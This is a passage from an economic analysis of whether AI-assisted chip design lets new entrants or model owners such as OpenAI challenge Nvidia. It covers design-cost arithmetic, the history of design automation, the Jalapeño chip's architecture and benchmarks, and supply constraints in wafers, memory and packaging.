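- AI doesn't make the manufacturing run cheaper. Cognichip says that each advanced tape-out costs $40 million to $100 million. If $100 million of the $500 million pays for a run and AI halves the rest, the fixed cost falls to $300 million and the threshold to about 16,700 chips. AI might save more by catching a bug that would have required a second run.

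- The companies that sell the tools may keep part of the gain. If they charged half of the $200 million saved in that example, the fixed cost would be $400 million and the threshold about 22,200.

- A custom chip also needs its own kernels and other software, which its owner has to maintain for as long as it uses the chip.

Faster design may help an entrant more than cheaper design. AI models change while engineers are still designing the chips to run them, and Mirhoseini regards this mismatch as the main obstacle to designing the two together. Suppose a two-year project carries a 40% risk that models will change enough to make a custom chip useless. The expected saving per chip then falls to 60% of the full amount, and the $500 million chip needs about 46,300 units to break even on average. If a shorter project cuts the risk to 20%, the threshold falls to about 34,700, even though design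 is no cheaper. Nvidia's programmable GPUs carry less of this risk, which is one reason buyers accept their price. Faster design would reduce that advantage.

### How earlier automation let Nvidia in

Engineers automated much of chip design once before, between the late 1970s and the 1990s, and the result broadly supports the case that design tools make entry easier. Until then, chip companies mostly designed and manufactured their own chips. Each factory had its own long list of rules for the width and spacing of wires, and designers learned them by working beside the people who ran the machines. Outsiders had little chance of producing a layout that a factory could print.

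Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center reduced these rules to a short list that students could learn. They expressed every dimension as a multiple of one length, λ (lambda), so a wire might have to be 2λ wide. When a factory could print finer features, λ shrank and designers could often still use the same layout. Their textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980), also taught engineers to build large chips out of repeated blocks, much as programmers build software.

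Conway showed that the method worked at a distance. In 1979 her group collected 82 designs from students and researchers at about a dozen universities over the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. The group combined the designs on shared wafers, which Hewlett-Packard made, and the designers had working chips about a month later. Sharing the wafers also split the cost of the masks among dozens of projects. The US government research agency DARPA soon backed a permanent service of the same kind, called MOSIS.

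Independent software companies came next. Large manufacturers had written their own design programs and kept them private. Daisy, Mentor Graphics and Valid started selling such programs in the early 1980s, and Synopsys, founded in 1986, made logic synthesis a commercial product. With synthesis, an engineer describes what a circuit should do, and the program selects and connects the gates. An EDA company earns more by selling the same program to many chip companies than by keeping it for one, so a start-up could buy roughly what an established firm could. (Siemens bought Mentor in 2017, which is how it came to be the third large EDA company.)

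New chip companies still needed someone to manufacture their designs. The fabless companies of the mid-1980s, such as Xilinx, had to use spare capacity at manufacturers that sold their own chips and could become rivals. TSMC, founded in 1987, made chips only for others. When Huang and two colleagues started Nvidia in 1993, the company could therefore enter the market without a factory or design programs of its own. Design automation may have saved Nvidia in 1997, when it was running out of money. It tested its RIVA 128 graphics chip on an emulator, a machine that imitates a chip before it is made. Nvidia then sent the design straight to production instead of spending months on prototypes, and the chip sold well.

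If history repeats itself, the next Nvidia could be a company with few designers. But the earlier wave of fabless companies needed three changes, and better design software was only one of them. While factories were still closed to outside customers, better tools let universities teach chip design, but a large fabless industry came much later. Today's entrants have a foundry that will in principle take any customer, though it lacks the capacity to serve them all.

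Cheaper design in the fabless era let Nvidia and many other companies enter the market for PC graphics chips, but most of the others then failed. Dozens of companies sold these chips in the mid-1990s. By the mid-2000s, Nvidia and ATI, which AMD later bought, had nearly the whole market for separate graphics cards.

### Who can buy the new tools

The earlier wave helped newcomers because EDA companies sold to everyone, and they are mostly doing so again. According to Synopsys (2025), its cloud service hosts more than 100 start-ups, and all users of that service can use its AI assistant. Cadence and Siemens also offer design agents. Synopsys lets customers combine its new agents with AI models from other companies, and claims that verification can finish up to 50 times faster, though that is a maximum and typical gains may be smaller. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for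 developing chips autonomously using AI*, reported that general availability was due by the end of 2026.

All of these agents still depend on the older design programs, as Downing observed. An agent proposes a change, and a conventional program checks whether the signals arrive on time. Architect Labs plans to rebuild the process from scratch, but it used commercial EDA tools to verify Redwood. Designless companies would therefore still pay the three large EDA suppliers, directly or through the firm that designs their chips. Those suppliers have a strong incentive to keep start-ups as customers, but also enough market power to charge them much of what they save by using AI.

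#### Nvidia's stake in Synopsys

In December 2025 Nvidia bought $2 billion of Synopsys shares, about 2.6% of the company, which is too small a stake to give it control. The two companies said their partnership "is not exclusive" and that both would keep working with the rest of the design-software industry. Synopsys would lose a lot if AMD, Google and Broadcom suspected it of favouring Nvidia and took their business to Cadence.

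Nvidia also gains from the partnership in less obvious ways. Synopsys is adapting its chip design and physical verification programs to run faster with Nvidia's CUDA-X libraries. It also developed its autonomous workflows with Nvidia technology (Synopsys, 2026). An engineer at a rival who wants the fastest version of these programs may have to run them on Nvidia's hardware. The rival could still design its chip, but part of its design budget would then go to Nvidia. Nvidia's engineers also learn early what the next version of the tools will do well.

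#### GPT-Synopsys and private models

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI and Synopsys announced GPT-Synopsys, an AI model that they will train to operate Synopsys's programs as an expert engineer would. An engineer will set a goal, such as lower power use, and agents will run the tools, read the results and revise the design until it meets the goal. The companies plan to sell the model, computing power and software licences worldwide as one package and share the revenue. The package is attractive to a small entrant, which would otherwise have to negotiate for all three and hire people to make them work together.

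The model will run on OpenAI's servers, however, so OpenAI can decide who gets access and which version they use. OpenAI also has its own chip, Jalapeño, so it may compete with its customers. The two companies promise to encrypt customers' data and not to train the model on it. Chip companies guard their designs closely, and some may refuse to send them to OpenAI regardless of the contract. But OpenAI is already applying its models to AMD's hardware as well as its own, so it evidently sees some advantage in helping other chip companies.

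AI developers usually have a model in-house for some time before customers can use it, and a few may never release their best one for chip design. In one small example, Ricursive Intelligence published the weights of a general-purpose language model (*Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*) but kept back the related model that powers its design platform.

A private model doesn't necessarily keep entrants out. Suppose the best public model halves the cost of designing the illustrative chip to $250 million, and a private model cuts it to $125 million. The small company still needs only 13,900 chips to break even, because that figure depends on its own design cost and Nvidia's prices, not on what others spend. A private model becomes a barrier if its owner uses it to produce much better chips, or sells chips at prices low enough to remove the saving.

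#### Export controls

Governments can close off the tools much faster than companies would. In May 2025 the US government told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell design software to China, and Synopsys stopped its sales there within days. The government lifted the restriction about six weeks later, in early July, as part of a trade deal, but Chinese chip companies had learned how quickly they could lose their main tools.

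A cut-off of this kind would do more damage if the tool were a hosted model. An engineer can often keep using an installed program, at least until the licence runs out, whereas OpenAI could end access to GPT-Synopsys within hours. After the United States cut Huawei off from American design software in 2019, the company found ways around the restrictions and was still selling AI chips in large numbers at the end of 2025. But Huawei had thousands of experienced designers and a government that wanted it to succeed. A designless company that lost its tools would not have the people to replace them.

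### Why leaders may spend more when design gets cheaper

Nvidia could respond to cheaper custom chips by cutting its prices. In the example where AI halves the design cost to $250 million, Nvidia would have to lower its price from $30,800 to $21,800 to halve the saving per chip to $9,000 and push the threshold back up to 27,800 chips. With a manufacturing cost of $6,400, its gross margin on the chip would fall only from 79% to 71%. But it would give up $9,000 of gross profit, more than a third, on every chip it would have sold anyway, so improving the chip may be a cheaper defence.

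The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why this response can leave an industry as concentrated as before. Sutton calls a fixed cost exogenous if every company must pay the same amount to enter, and endogenous if companies choose how much to spend on making their product more attractive, for example through research or advertising. Cheaper design tools have very different effects in the two cases.

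People who expect AI design tools to make entry easier have in mind roughly a model in which the fixed cost of entry, F, is exogenous, meaning that companies don't choose it. In a simple version, N equal companies share total sales of S, and each earns S/N² before fixed costs. New companies enter until these earnings just cover F, so N is about √(S/F). With sales of $100 billion and a fixed cost of $500 million, there is room for 14 companies. If the fixed cost halves, there is room for 20.

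Now let each company choose the quality of its chip, u. Reaching that quality costs F₀ × u^β, where F₀ sets how expensive design is in general and β how steeply the cost rises with quality. Buyers compare quality per dollar, so a better chip wins sales from every rival. When companies choose the most profitable quality and enter until profits run out, the number of companies satisfies

2(N − 1)² = β × N

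If β is 4.5, N is 4. Neither S nor F₀ appears in the equation, so a larger market or cheaper tools won't let a fifth company enter. If AI halves F₀, each of the four keeps spending $6.25 billion and uses the savings to build a chip that is about 17% better. An entrant could once have designed a respectable chip for $250 million, but buyers now expect one that costs 25 times as much to design.

Chip design tools improved enormously between Nvidia's RIVA 128, which had 3.5 million transistors, and its B200, which has 208 billion. Nvidia used the improvement to build chips with about 60,000 times as many transistors, and its design teams grew too. Sunil Shenoy, a former head of engineering at Intel who praised Redwood in Architect Labs' announcement, recalled that one or two engineers could design a chip when he started four decades ago. He said that a single chip came to take enormous teams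 several years, despite every advance in the tools.

The objection is weaker in today's market. Sutton's model assumes that companies enter until no profit is left, but Nvidia's margins are still wide enough that a rival could sell a somewhat worse chip for much less and make a good profit.

The model also assumes that all buyers want the same kind of quality. Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), describes industries in which they don't. Makers of flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases, spend heavily on research, yet no company dominates. Different uses require different types of meter, and improving one type wins few customers from the others. The same could happen with AI chips if AI models and their uses become more varied. Goldie expects custom chips in hearing aids, augmented-reality glasses and satellites, and Redwood is meant for robots. A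 better B200 does little to win those customers. In large data centres, buyers still mostly want the most computing per dollar and per watt, and Nvidia would gain most there from outspending an entrant.

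## The case that the lead passes to companies that own the AI models

A company that runs its own AI models avoids many of the problems a new chipmaker faces. It is its own customer, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to leave Nvidia. It knows roughly what its models will need in two years because it is developing them, and it can use its best AI to help design the chip before anyone else has access to that AI. People who hold the third position accept that better chips and better AI speed up each other's development, but they expect the benefit to go to companies such as Google and OpenAI, which own models and buy chips, while Nvidia gradually loses its biggest customers.

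### OpenAI's account of the cycle

OpenAI (2026) described a "flywheel" behind its progress when it announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. Better infrastructure makes computing cheaper, which helps OpenAI train and run more capable models. Those models lead to better products, which bring in revenue to pay for the next generation of infrastructure. OpenAI's finance chief calls this a "compounding advantage" in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026).

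This cycle would work even if people designed every chip by hand. But AI models can also improve the hardware directly, without the company first having to earn money from customers. The case for a self-reinforcing lead is stronger if this direct effect is large.

Electricity is the best-supported part of the longer route. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that OpenAI is short of data-centre power, not money. The amount it can sell is therefore limited by how much work it gets from each watt. If it gives half of a data centre's power to chips that do 1.7 times as much work per watt as the old ones, the site's total output rises by 35% without a new grid connection. But a rival can get a similar increase by buying Nvidia's next generation of chips, so OpenAI's lead depends on how far its own chip beats the best one on sale.

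OpenAI also says AI-assisted design can lower the cost of computing across the industry, which would help its rivals. Its behaviour so far fits both accounts, since it is keeping Jalapeño for itself but also improving AMD's chips and planning to sell a chip-design model with Synopsys.

### Who built Jalapeño, and how long it took

OpenAI began hiring a chip team in mid-2024. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* dates the first reports of OpenAI's talks with Broadcom to July 2024. Richard Ho, who leads the team, previously played a key role in Google's custom chips, so OpenAI started with experience that most newcomers lack.

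OpenAI did the core design. Broadcom turned it into a physical chip and supplied the networking technology, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip on one of its 3-nanometre processes.

OpenAI says that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months. Both periods end with the tape-out in November 2025. The longer one starts with the first hires, in about July 2024. The shorter one starts in about February 2025, which fits a report by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) that OpenAI was using its GPT-4o model on the design from early 2025. Between those dates, the team presumably recruited more people and decided what kind of chip to build. Sixteen months is the better guide for another company starting from nothing.

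Neither figure says when OpenAI will have many chips to use:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI hires the first team members |
| About February 2025 | Initial design begins |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers start testing the first chips |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes benchmark results |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to have a limited number of systems running |
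| Late 2027 | SemiAnalysis expects most of the production volume |

The time from OpenAI's first hires to large volumes is about 40 months, and the nine months of design are less than a quarter of it. If AI had doubled the speed of the design work again, OpenAI would have gained four or five months.

A company can also develop its first chip quickly without AI. Google started its first TPU in 2013, after calculating that three minutes of voice search a day per user would double its data centres' computing load. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google reported in 2017 that the company had designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. It was far simpler than Jalapeño, but like Jalapeño it only ran models and didn't train them.

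### How the chip works

A language model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it has to read from memory the model's weights (its learned numbers) and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the conversation so far. The arithmetic units are often idle until this data arrives.

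Jalapeño can read 15.4 terabytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory. If it had to read 154 gigabytes of model weights for every token, one chip could produce at most 100 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it did the arithmetic. Eight chips that each held an eighth of the weights could in principle produce 800, but they would have to combine their results after every step, and slow links between them would cancel much of the gain.

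OpenAI therefore focused on shortening the distance data travels. It divided the memory into slices and placed a group of processor cores close to each one, so each core mostly reads weights and cache from its own slice. A dedicated network combines the cores' results. A rack holds 128 chips, and OpenAI can join 16 racks into one system of 2,048 chips.

Like Google's TPU, Jalapeño multiplies matrices with a systolic array, a grid of simple multipliers that pass data to their neighbours. Each multiplier keeps its weight while the inputs stream past, which saves the energy of fetching the weight again. Shan and colleagues note that Jalapeño's arrays can handle smaller matrices than the TPU's, so they waste less capacity on models whose dimensions don't fit the array neatly.

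OpenAI also uses the same chips for prefill and decode. Systems built on Nvidia and AMD GPUs often run faster with separate pools of chips for the two phases, but one pool sits idle whenever the mix of requests changes. For instance, long prompts with short answers overload the prefill chips and leave the decode chips mostly idle. A company that can observe its own traffic is well placed to judge which arrangement wastes less capacity.

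Jalapeño's peak arithmetic speed is less unusual. A revised version that TSMC is already making should reach 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second at 700 watts. One die of Nvidia's new Rubin GPU reaches 17.5 quadrillion at 900 to 1,150 watts. Per watt, Jalapeño is between level with Rubin and about 26% ahead. Any larger advantage has to come from keeping its arithmetic units busy more of the time than Rubin does.

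SemiAnalysis also rejects the common description of Jalapeño as a chip tuned to OpenAI's own models. The chip ran other developers' models well, and OpenAI's engineers got the video game Doom running on it. This flexibility makes the chip more useful, but it weakens the argument that only a model's owner can design the right hardware for it. Nvidia, which works with nearly every AI developer, also knows a lot about language models in general.

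### What AI contributed to the design

AI models rewrote some of the arithmetic circuits to take up less space. OpenAI said in August that the rewrites had cut the area of the vector units, which apply the same operation to many numbers at once, by 8% and the area of the matrix engine by 10%. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The changes worked in the manufactured chip.

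In November OpenAI raised the figure for the vector units to 13%. That figure counts only standard cells, the small ready-made blocks of logic that programs assemble into circuits. The August figure may also have included memory, which would make the same saving look smaller.

These savings are useful but can't explain most of Jalapeño's performance. If the matrix engines filled 40% of the die and the vector units 10%, shrinking them by 10% and 8% would free just under 5% of the die. The choice of architecture, the newer memory and the manufacturing process must matter far more.

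Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was similarly modest about the optimisations. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes him as saying that human designers could have found all of them. He said the experts often had the same idea on their lists but would have needed another month to get to it. OpenAI also says that AI shortened the cycles of designing, measuring and verifying, but not by how much. When the chip came out, it was unclear whether OpenAI and Broadcom had used AI extensively, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor*. Broadcom's experience with several generations of TPU probably explains part of the speed of development.

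This work did not depend entirely on a secret model. GPT-4o had been public since May 2024, so Nvidia or AMD could have tried the same thing in early 2025. OpenAI had an advantage because it could run the model on a very large scale and train it further for the task. Later generations will be a better test, since OpenAI now has much stronger models, some of them available only internally.

AI made a clearer difference to the software. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped the team get three models running fast within two months. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and none had been in the original production plan. On selected parts of one model, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Jalapeño's designers had planned for AI to program the chip. They gave it a predictable structure to make this easy, and relied on Codex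 to find the best way of fetching data for each task.

OpenAI has since shown that its methods work on another company's chips. According to ifeng, its models improved important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI says the work took less than five months and would normally take about a year. AMD has already put some of the changes into designs it recently sent for manufacture. So a model owner's skill in chip design can also strengthen a merchant chip seller, if the owner finds it worthwhile to share it.

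### Results against Blackwell

OpenAI tested the Jalapeño chip on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with the GB200 and GB300, Nvidia systems built on two versions of the Blackwell GPU. Work per watt here means the maximum tokens processed per second per watt of the chip's rated power.

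| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's work per watt relative to Nvidia's | Seconds to finish a request, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Top speed for one user in tokens per second, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 and 1.80 | 1,459 and 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 670B | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 and 5.99 | 700 and 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 1T | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 and 5.31 | 694 and 182 |

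The number after each model's name is its size in parameters, from 120 billion to a trillion. OpenAI says that Jalapeño's advantage was even larger on OpenAI's own frontier models, and suggests that the architecture becomes more valuable as workloads get larger. But in the public results for work per watt, Jalapeño's advantage over the same GB300 is smaller on Kimi than on the smaller DeepSeek model. OpenAI hasn't published the internal results that would settle the matter.

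Measuring per watt also favours a chip with a low power rating. A GB300 GPU is rated at 1,400 watts, twice as much as a Jalapeño. On DeepSeek, OpenAI's figures convert to about 13,700 tokens a second per chip for Jalapeño and about 16,500 for the GB300. On Kimi, Jalapeño processes 23% fewer tokens per chip than the GB300. Jalapeño's output per chip is still respectable, since it has one large compute die and the GB300 has two. An owner short of electricity would choose Jalapeño, but one who can only get a fixed number of chips might not.

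OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño did 54 to 104 times as much work per watt at the fastest response speed the Nvidia systems could reach. At that speed a GPU system serves very few users at once and wastes most of its capacity, so this is Nvidia's worst case. The result matters for products that need very quick answers but is a poor guide to ordinary use.

### Results against Vera Rubin

SemiAnalysis considers the comparison with Blackwell somewhat unfair. Jalapeño uses a newer type of memory, HBM4, as does Vera Rubin, the Nvidia system that follows Blackwell. Rubin taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño. In August 2026, customers were starting to receive Rubin systems, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

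Jalapeño still produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in results published in July, even though Rubin used speculative decoding. In this technique, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than producing them one by one. The two chips produced almost the same number of tokens per dollar of total cost. Shan and colleagues say that speculative decoding typically cuts the cost of a token to between a third and a fifth of what it would otherwise be, so Jalapeño may become considerably cheaper once it uses the technique too.

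SemiAnalysis also found that Rubin did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 did in 2025, when the GB200's software was as immature as Rubin's is now. Jalapeño beat the GB200 by only 1.9 times in OpenAI's own test, but the two multiples don't share a baseline, so the gap between them doesn't contradict Jalapeño's lead.

All of Jalapeño's numbers come from OpenAI. SemiAnalysis watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory and checked that the models' answers were as accurate as on Nvidia chips, but it didn't run its full set of tests. Each request in the runs was a single exchange with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. AI agents work through long tasks in many steps, which puts more strain on the memory and the serving software. SemiAnalysis has a benchmark for such work, AgentX, but has seen no Jalapeño results on it. The three models tested were also older than the ones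 on which Nvidia and AMD had published results.

The comparison may change by the time the chips arrive in large numbers. OpenAI's revised chip should do about 25% more work per watt than the samples in these tests. But Nvidia will have had another year to improve Rubin's software, and it plans to release a more powerful version, Rubin Ultra, in 2027.

OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. A rack of 128 chips and its control processors together need about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips. Broadcom ships that many TPUs in about nine days. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*, OpenAI's larger target is 10 gigawatts of its own chips by 2029. That would be about 8 million Jalapeño chips.

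OpenAI will still buy chips from others, including Nvidia for training. "We're going to need a lot of compute," Ho said in August in Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. He couldn't imagine when OpenAI would have chips to spare for other companies. By late September, OpenAI had left open the possibility of a wider rollout but expected to have its "hands full" for a long time, Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*. In October, it announced that it planned to buy TPUs from Google.

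### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

Google fits the third position better than OpenAI does. It has designed TPUs for more than a decade, trains its Gemini models on them, and has used its own AI systems, AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve, to improve parts of the chips. TPUs both train and run models, while OpenAI's Jalapeño chip only runs them.

Google also sells TPUs to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its main competitors in AI models, which suggests that owning the chips doesn't currently give Google a decisive advantage. As long as Nvidia's GPUs are nearly as good, refusing to sell TPUs would cost Google revenue without slowing its competitors much, because they would buy GPUs instead. If TPUs became much better than Nvidia's chips, Google would have more reason to keep them for itself.

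Amazon reached this market even though its own Nova models have trailed the best ones. In 2015 it bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip-design company whose engineers went on to create the Trainium chip. Amazon has sold Trainium capacity on a large scale, above all to Anthropic, whose engineers write low-level software for the chip and advise on its design. Working this closely with a customer has therefore given Amazon much of the benefit that a leading model developer gets from knowing its own workloads.

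Anthropic is in the opposite position. Its Claude models are among the best, but it has no chip of its own and rents or buys TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. Axios reported that Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to design chips in-house. A team that started then and moved at OpenAI's pace would have chips in large volumes around the end of 2029. Stronger AI might shorten the design stage, but it would speed up manufacturing and deployment less. Until Anthropic has its own chips, much of what it earns from its models goes to its chip suppliers, and its huge TPU commitments strengthen Google in particular.

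### Why Meta and Microsoft have been slower

Meta and Microsoft had money, huge workloads and data centres to fill, and both started designing AI chips well before OpenAI. Shan and colleagues write that the two companies' AI chip programmes have made little progress. Epoch AI leaves Meta's and Microsoft's chips out of its ownership estimates and says that both companies produce far fewer than Google or Amazon.

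Reuters reported that Meta abandoned its first inference chip in 2022, after a small-scale test, and ordered large numbers of Nvidia GPUs instead. Its later chips have mainly run the systems that choose which posts and adverts its users see. Those systems are an enormous workload, but they differ from language models, so Meta's knowledge of them was of limited use when demand moved to chatbots and agents.

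Microsoft announced its Maia 100 AI chip in November 2023. The chip's successor was delayed by at least six months, into 2026. The Information attributed the delay partly to staff departures and to late design changes, some of which OpenAI had requested. Microsoft had extensive access to OpenAI's models throughout this period, as well as direct advice from OpenAI, but these didn't make up for the design changes and the loss of staff.

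A supporter of the third position could reply that these failures came before AI was much good at designing circuits, and that Meta or Microsoft would do better today. That may be true, but OpenAI's experienced team and capable partner also help explain its success. One promising chip and two disappointing programmes are too few cases to separate the effect of AI from that of good engineers.

Microsoft may still benefit from Jalapeño. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said in November 2025 that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's chip designs under their partnership. Broadcom expects Microsoft to be among the first to put the chips into commercial use.

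### Custom chips still depend on Broadcom

Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, has been telling AI companies that they need their own chips. "You cannot, should not rely on some other third-party GPU," he said, according to Axios. Broadcom sells custom chips, so a company that takes his advice often depends on Broadcom instead of Nvidia. Google and OpenAI use Broadcom, and Meta has worked with it.

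OpenAI depends on Broadcom for more than physical design. Each Jalapeño rack probably contains ten of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chips, which carry data between the accelerators. Broadcom also has long experience with high-speed links, whose circuits must send clean electrical signals through metres of cable. The AI work OpenAI has described concerned digital arithmetic, and it would have to extend much further before OpenAI could do without such a partner.

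SemiAnalysis describes Broadcom's margins as lower than Nvidia's but still high, so part of the saving from a custom chip goes to Broadcom. But Google has brought in MediaTek as a second partner, and Amazon does more of the work itself, with help from Marvell and the Taiwanese company Alchip. Competition among these partners would leave more of the saving with the model owners. If Broadcom stays well ahead, it could take a good share of the profit that Nvidia loses.

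### Open competition or a new concentration

Custom chips have already given large buyers more bargaining power. Friar says a credible choice of suppliers helps OpenAI keep prices in check, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes negotiating leverage as one of the chip's main benefits. TechInsights doesn't count Jalapeño as a direct competitor to Nvidia, because the chip is for OpenAI's own use and can't train models. Still, OpenAI can ask Nvidia for a lower price on inference chips if it has other chips to run its models on.

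The market would remain concentrated even if the third position proved largely correct. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The shares of computing power sold in late 2025 give about 4,800. If Nvidia then lost 20 percentage points, half to Google and half to OpenAI, the index would fall to about 3,200, still above 1,800, the threshold US competition authorities use for a highly concentrated market.

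The index also counts a chip that OpenAI keeps for itself the same way as one that anybody can buy. A small AI developer can't get a Jalapeño, so it would still choose among Nvidia, AMD and the chips that cloud companies rent out. If Jalapeño's successors cut the cost of running a model to a third of what Nvidia's customers pay, OpenAI could charge prices that the small developer couldn't match. This hasn't happened, because Jalapeño only roughly matches Rubin in tokens per dollar today, and Nvidia's margins are wide enough for it to respond with lower prices.

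The companies are also linked by ownership, not only by purchases. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and supply its chips. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. AMD has given OpenAI a warrant, meaning a right to buy shares on agreed terms, for up to 160 million of its shares, according to the trade news site I-Connect007. That was about a tenth of AMD at the time. OpenAI therefore gains if AMD's accelerators succeed, which may help explain why it is willing to improve them. A new AI developer or chip company would have to compete with firms that are each other's customers, suppliers and shareholders.

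Smaller buyers could still benefit indirectly. Each Jalapeño chip OpenAI installs may replace a GPU it would otherwise have ordered, which leaves more of Nvidia's output for everyone else. But this only works if making Jalapeño doesn't take wafers, memory and packaging that Nvidia would have used for GPUs.

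## The case that manufacturing capacity decides who leads

OpenAI's Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin both need wafers from TSMC and the same type of memory, so the two companies compete for them even though OpenAI doesn't sell its chip. People who hold the fourth position think this competition decides who leads. An AI system might design an excellent accelerator in two weeks, but its owner would still have to compete with other buyers for the output of factories that take years to build.

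### What a chip needs besides a design

The times below are rough and refer to a large increase in capacity.

| Input | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Two to four years for a new factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two to three years for a new factory, less to convert an old one |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Amkor, SPIL and others | One to two years |
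| Package substrates | About half a dozen Asian companies | About two years |
| Sites with power | Utilities and data-centre developers | Two to three years |

Nvidia itself can't get enough of these. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, the company said customers' forecasts pointed to its growth doubling the next year. Huang's later answers suggest this meant growth of about 100%. Nvidia expected only about 70% because supply was limited. On those figures, it would deliver about 85% of what customers wanted (1.7 ÷ 2). The true shortfall may be smaller, since buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its forecast in November. In August it had expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Huang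 said of the supply chain that "everybody is really running flat out", according to Fortune (2026).

Memory looks like the tightest input in late 2026. Kress told investors that prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same number of bits, so making more of it for AI leaves less memory for other products. Nvidia's sales of chips for consumer PCs have suffered as a result. Nvidia is the largest buyer in the market, but it evidently can't dictate terms to three memory suppliers. It has had to accept a lower gross margin and will raise its own prices in early 2027 to recover part of the cost.

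Wafers are the most concentrated input. Samsung and Intel have advanced factories too, and Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung in 2025 for its own AI chips. But a designer can't move a finished layout from TSMC to Samsung without redoing much of the physical design, because each foundry has its own design rules and circuit blocks. AI tools could make that work a lot cheaper, which is one way better design might make manufacturing capacity less decisive.

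Advanced packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023, when TSMC's chairman said the shortage would last about 18 months. TSMC roughly doubled its capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025, yet Nvidia is still paying for more. In November 2026, Nvidia announced packaging expansions with Amkor and SPIL, and a deal with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the small, dense circuit boards that connect packaged chips to the rest of the server. Kinsus will dedicate more than 3.5 times as much capacity to Nvidia as it does now. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and the full increase is due in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the announcement, even though Kinsus already has the campus.

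An electricity shortage is different because it favours the most efficient chip, which could come from a newcomer. Huang said customers now often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead.

AI can speed up some of this work, such as planning a factory or finding the cause of defects. But a wafer takes about three months to go through an advanced factory, so engineers wait that long to see the full result of a change. This fits Forethought's view that AI will take over chip production last.

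### How Nvidia turns cash into priority

A memory company that builds a factory for AI chips takes a big risk, because demand may have fallen by the time the factory opens. A customer can take on part of that risk by promising to buy a certain quantity for several years, or by paying in advance to fund construction. In return, the supplier reserves output for that customer.

Nvidia's promises of this kind have grown almost eightfold in a year:

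| End of quarter | Nvidia's supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The October 2025 figure comes from a copy of Nvidia's financial commentary on Boardroom Alpha and may be defined slightly differently from the later figures. At the October 2026 quarter's rate, $390 billion equals more than three years of Nvidia's cost of sales and more than eleven years of AMD's data-centre revenue. Shilov puts the total at $540 billion, including commitments to customers.

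Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that the $279 billion was mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities, and that $267 billion of it fell due by January 2029. Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of these agreements before it places firm orders, so the total is more than it is bound to pay. A supplier would still prefer a flexible commitment from Nvidia to a firm one from a start-up that may fail within two years.

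A newcomer needs a lot of cash to manufacture its chips, even if AI has made them cheap to design. Epoch AI estimated, before much of the rise in memory prices, that a B200 costs $6,400 to make. At that price, 100,000 similar chips would cost $640 million. If AI halved the $500 million design cost in the earlier example to $250 million, manufacturing would cost over two and a half times as much as design. A supplier that doesn't trust the newcomer's credit may want much of the money up front.

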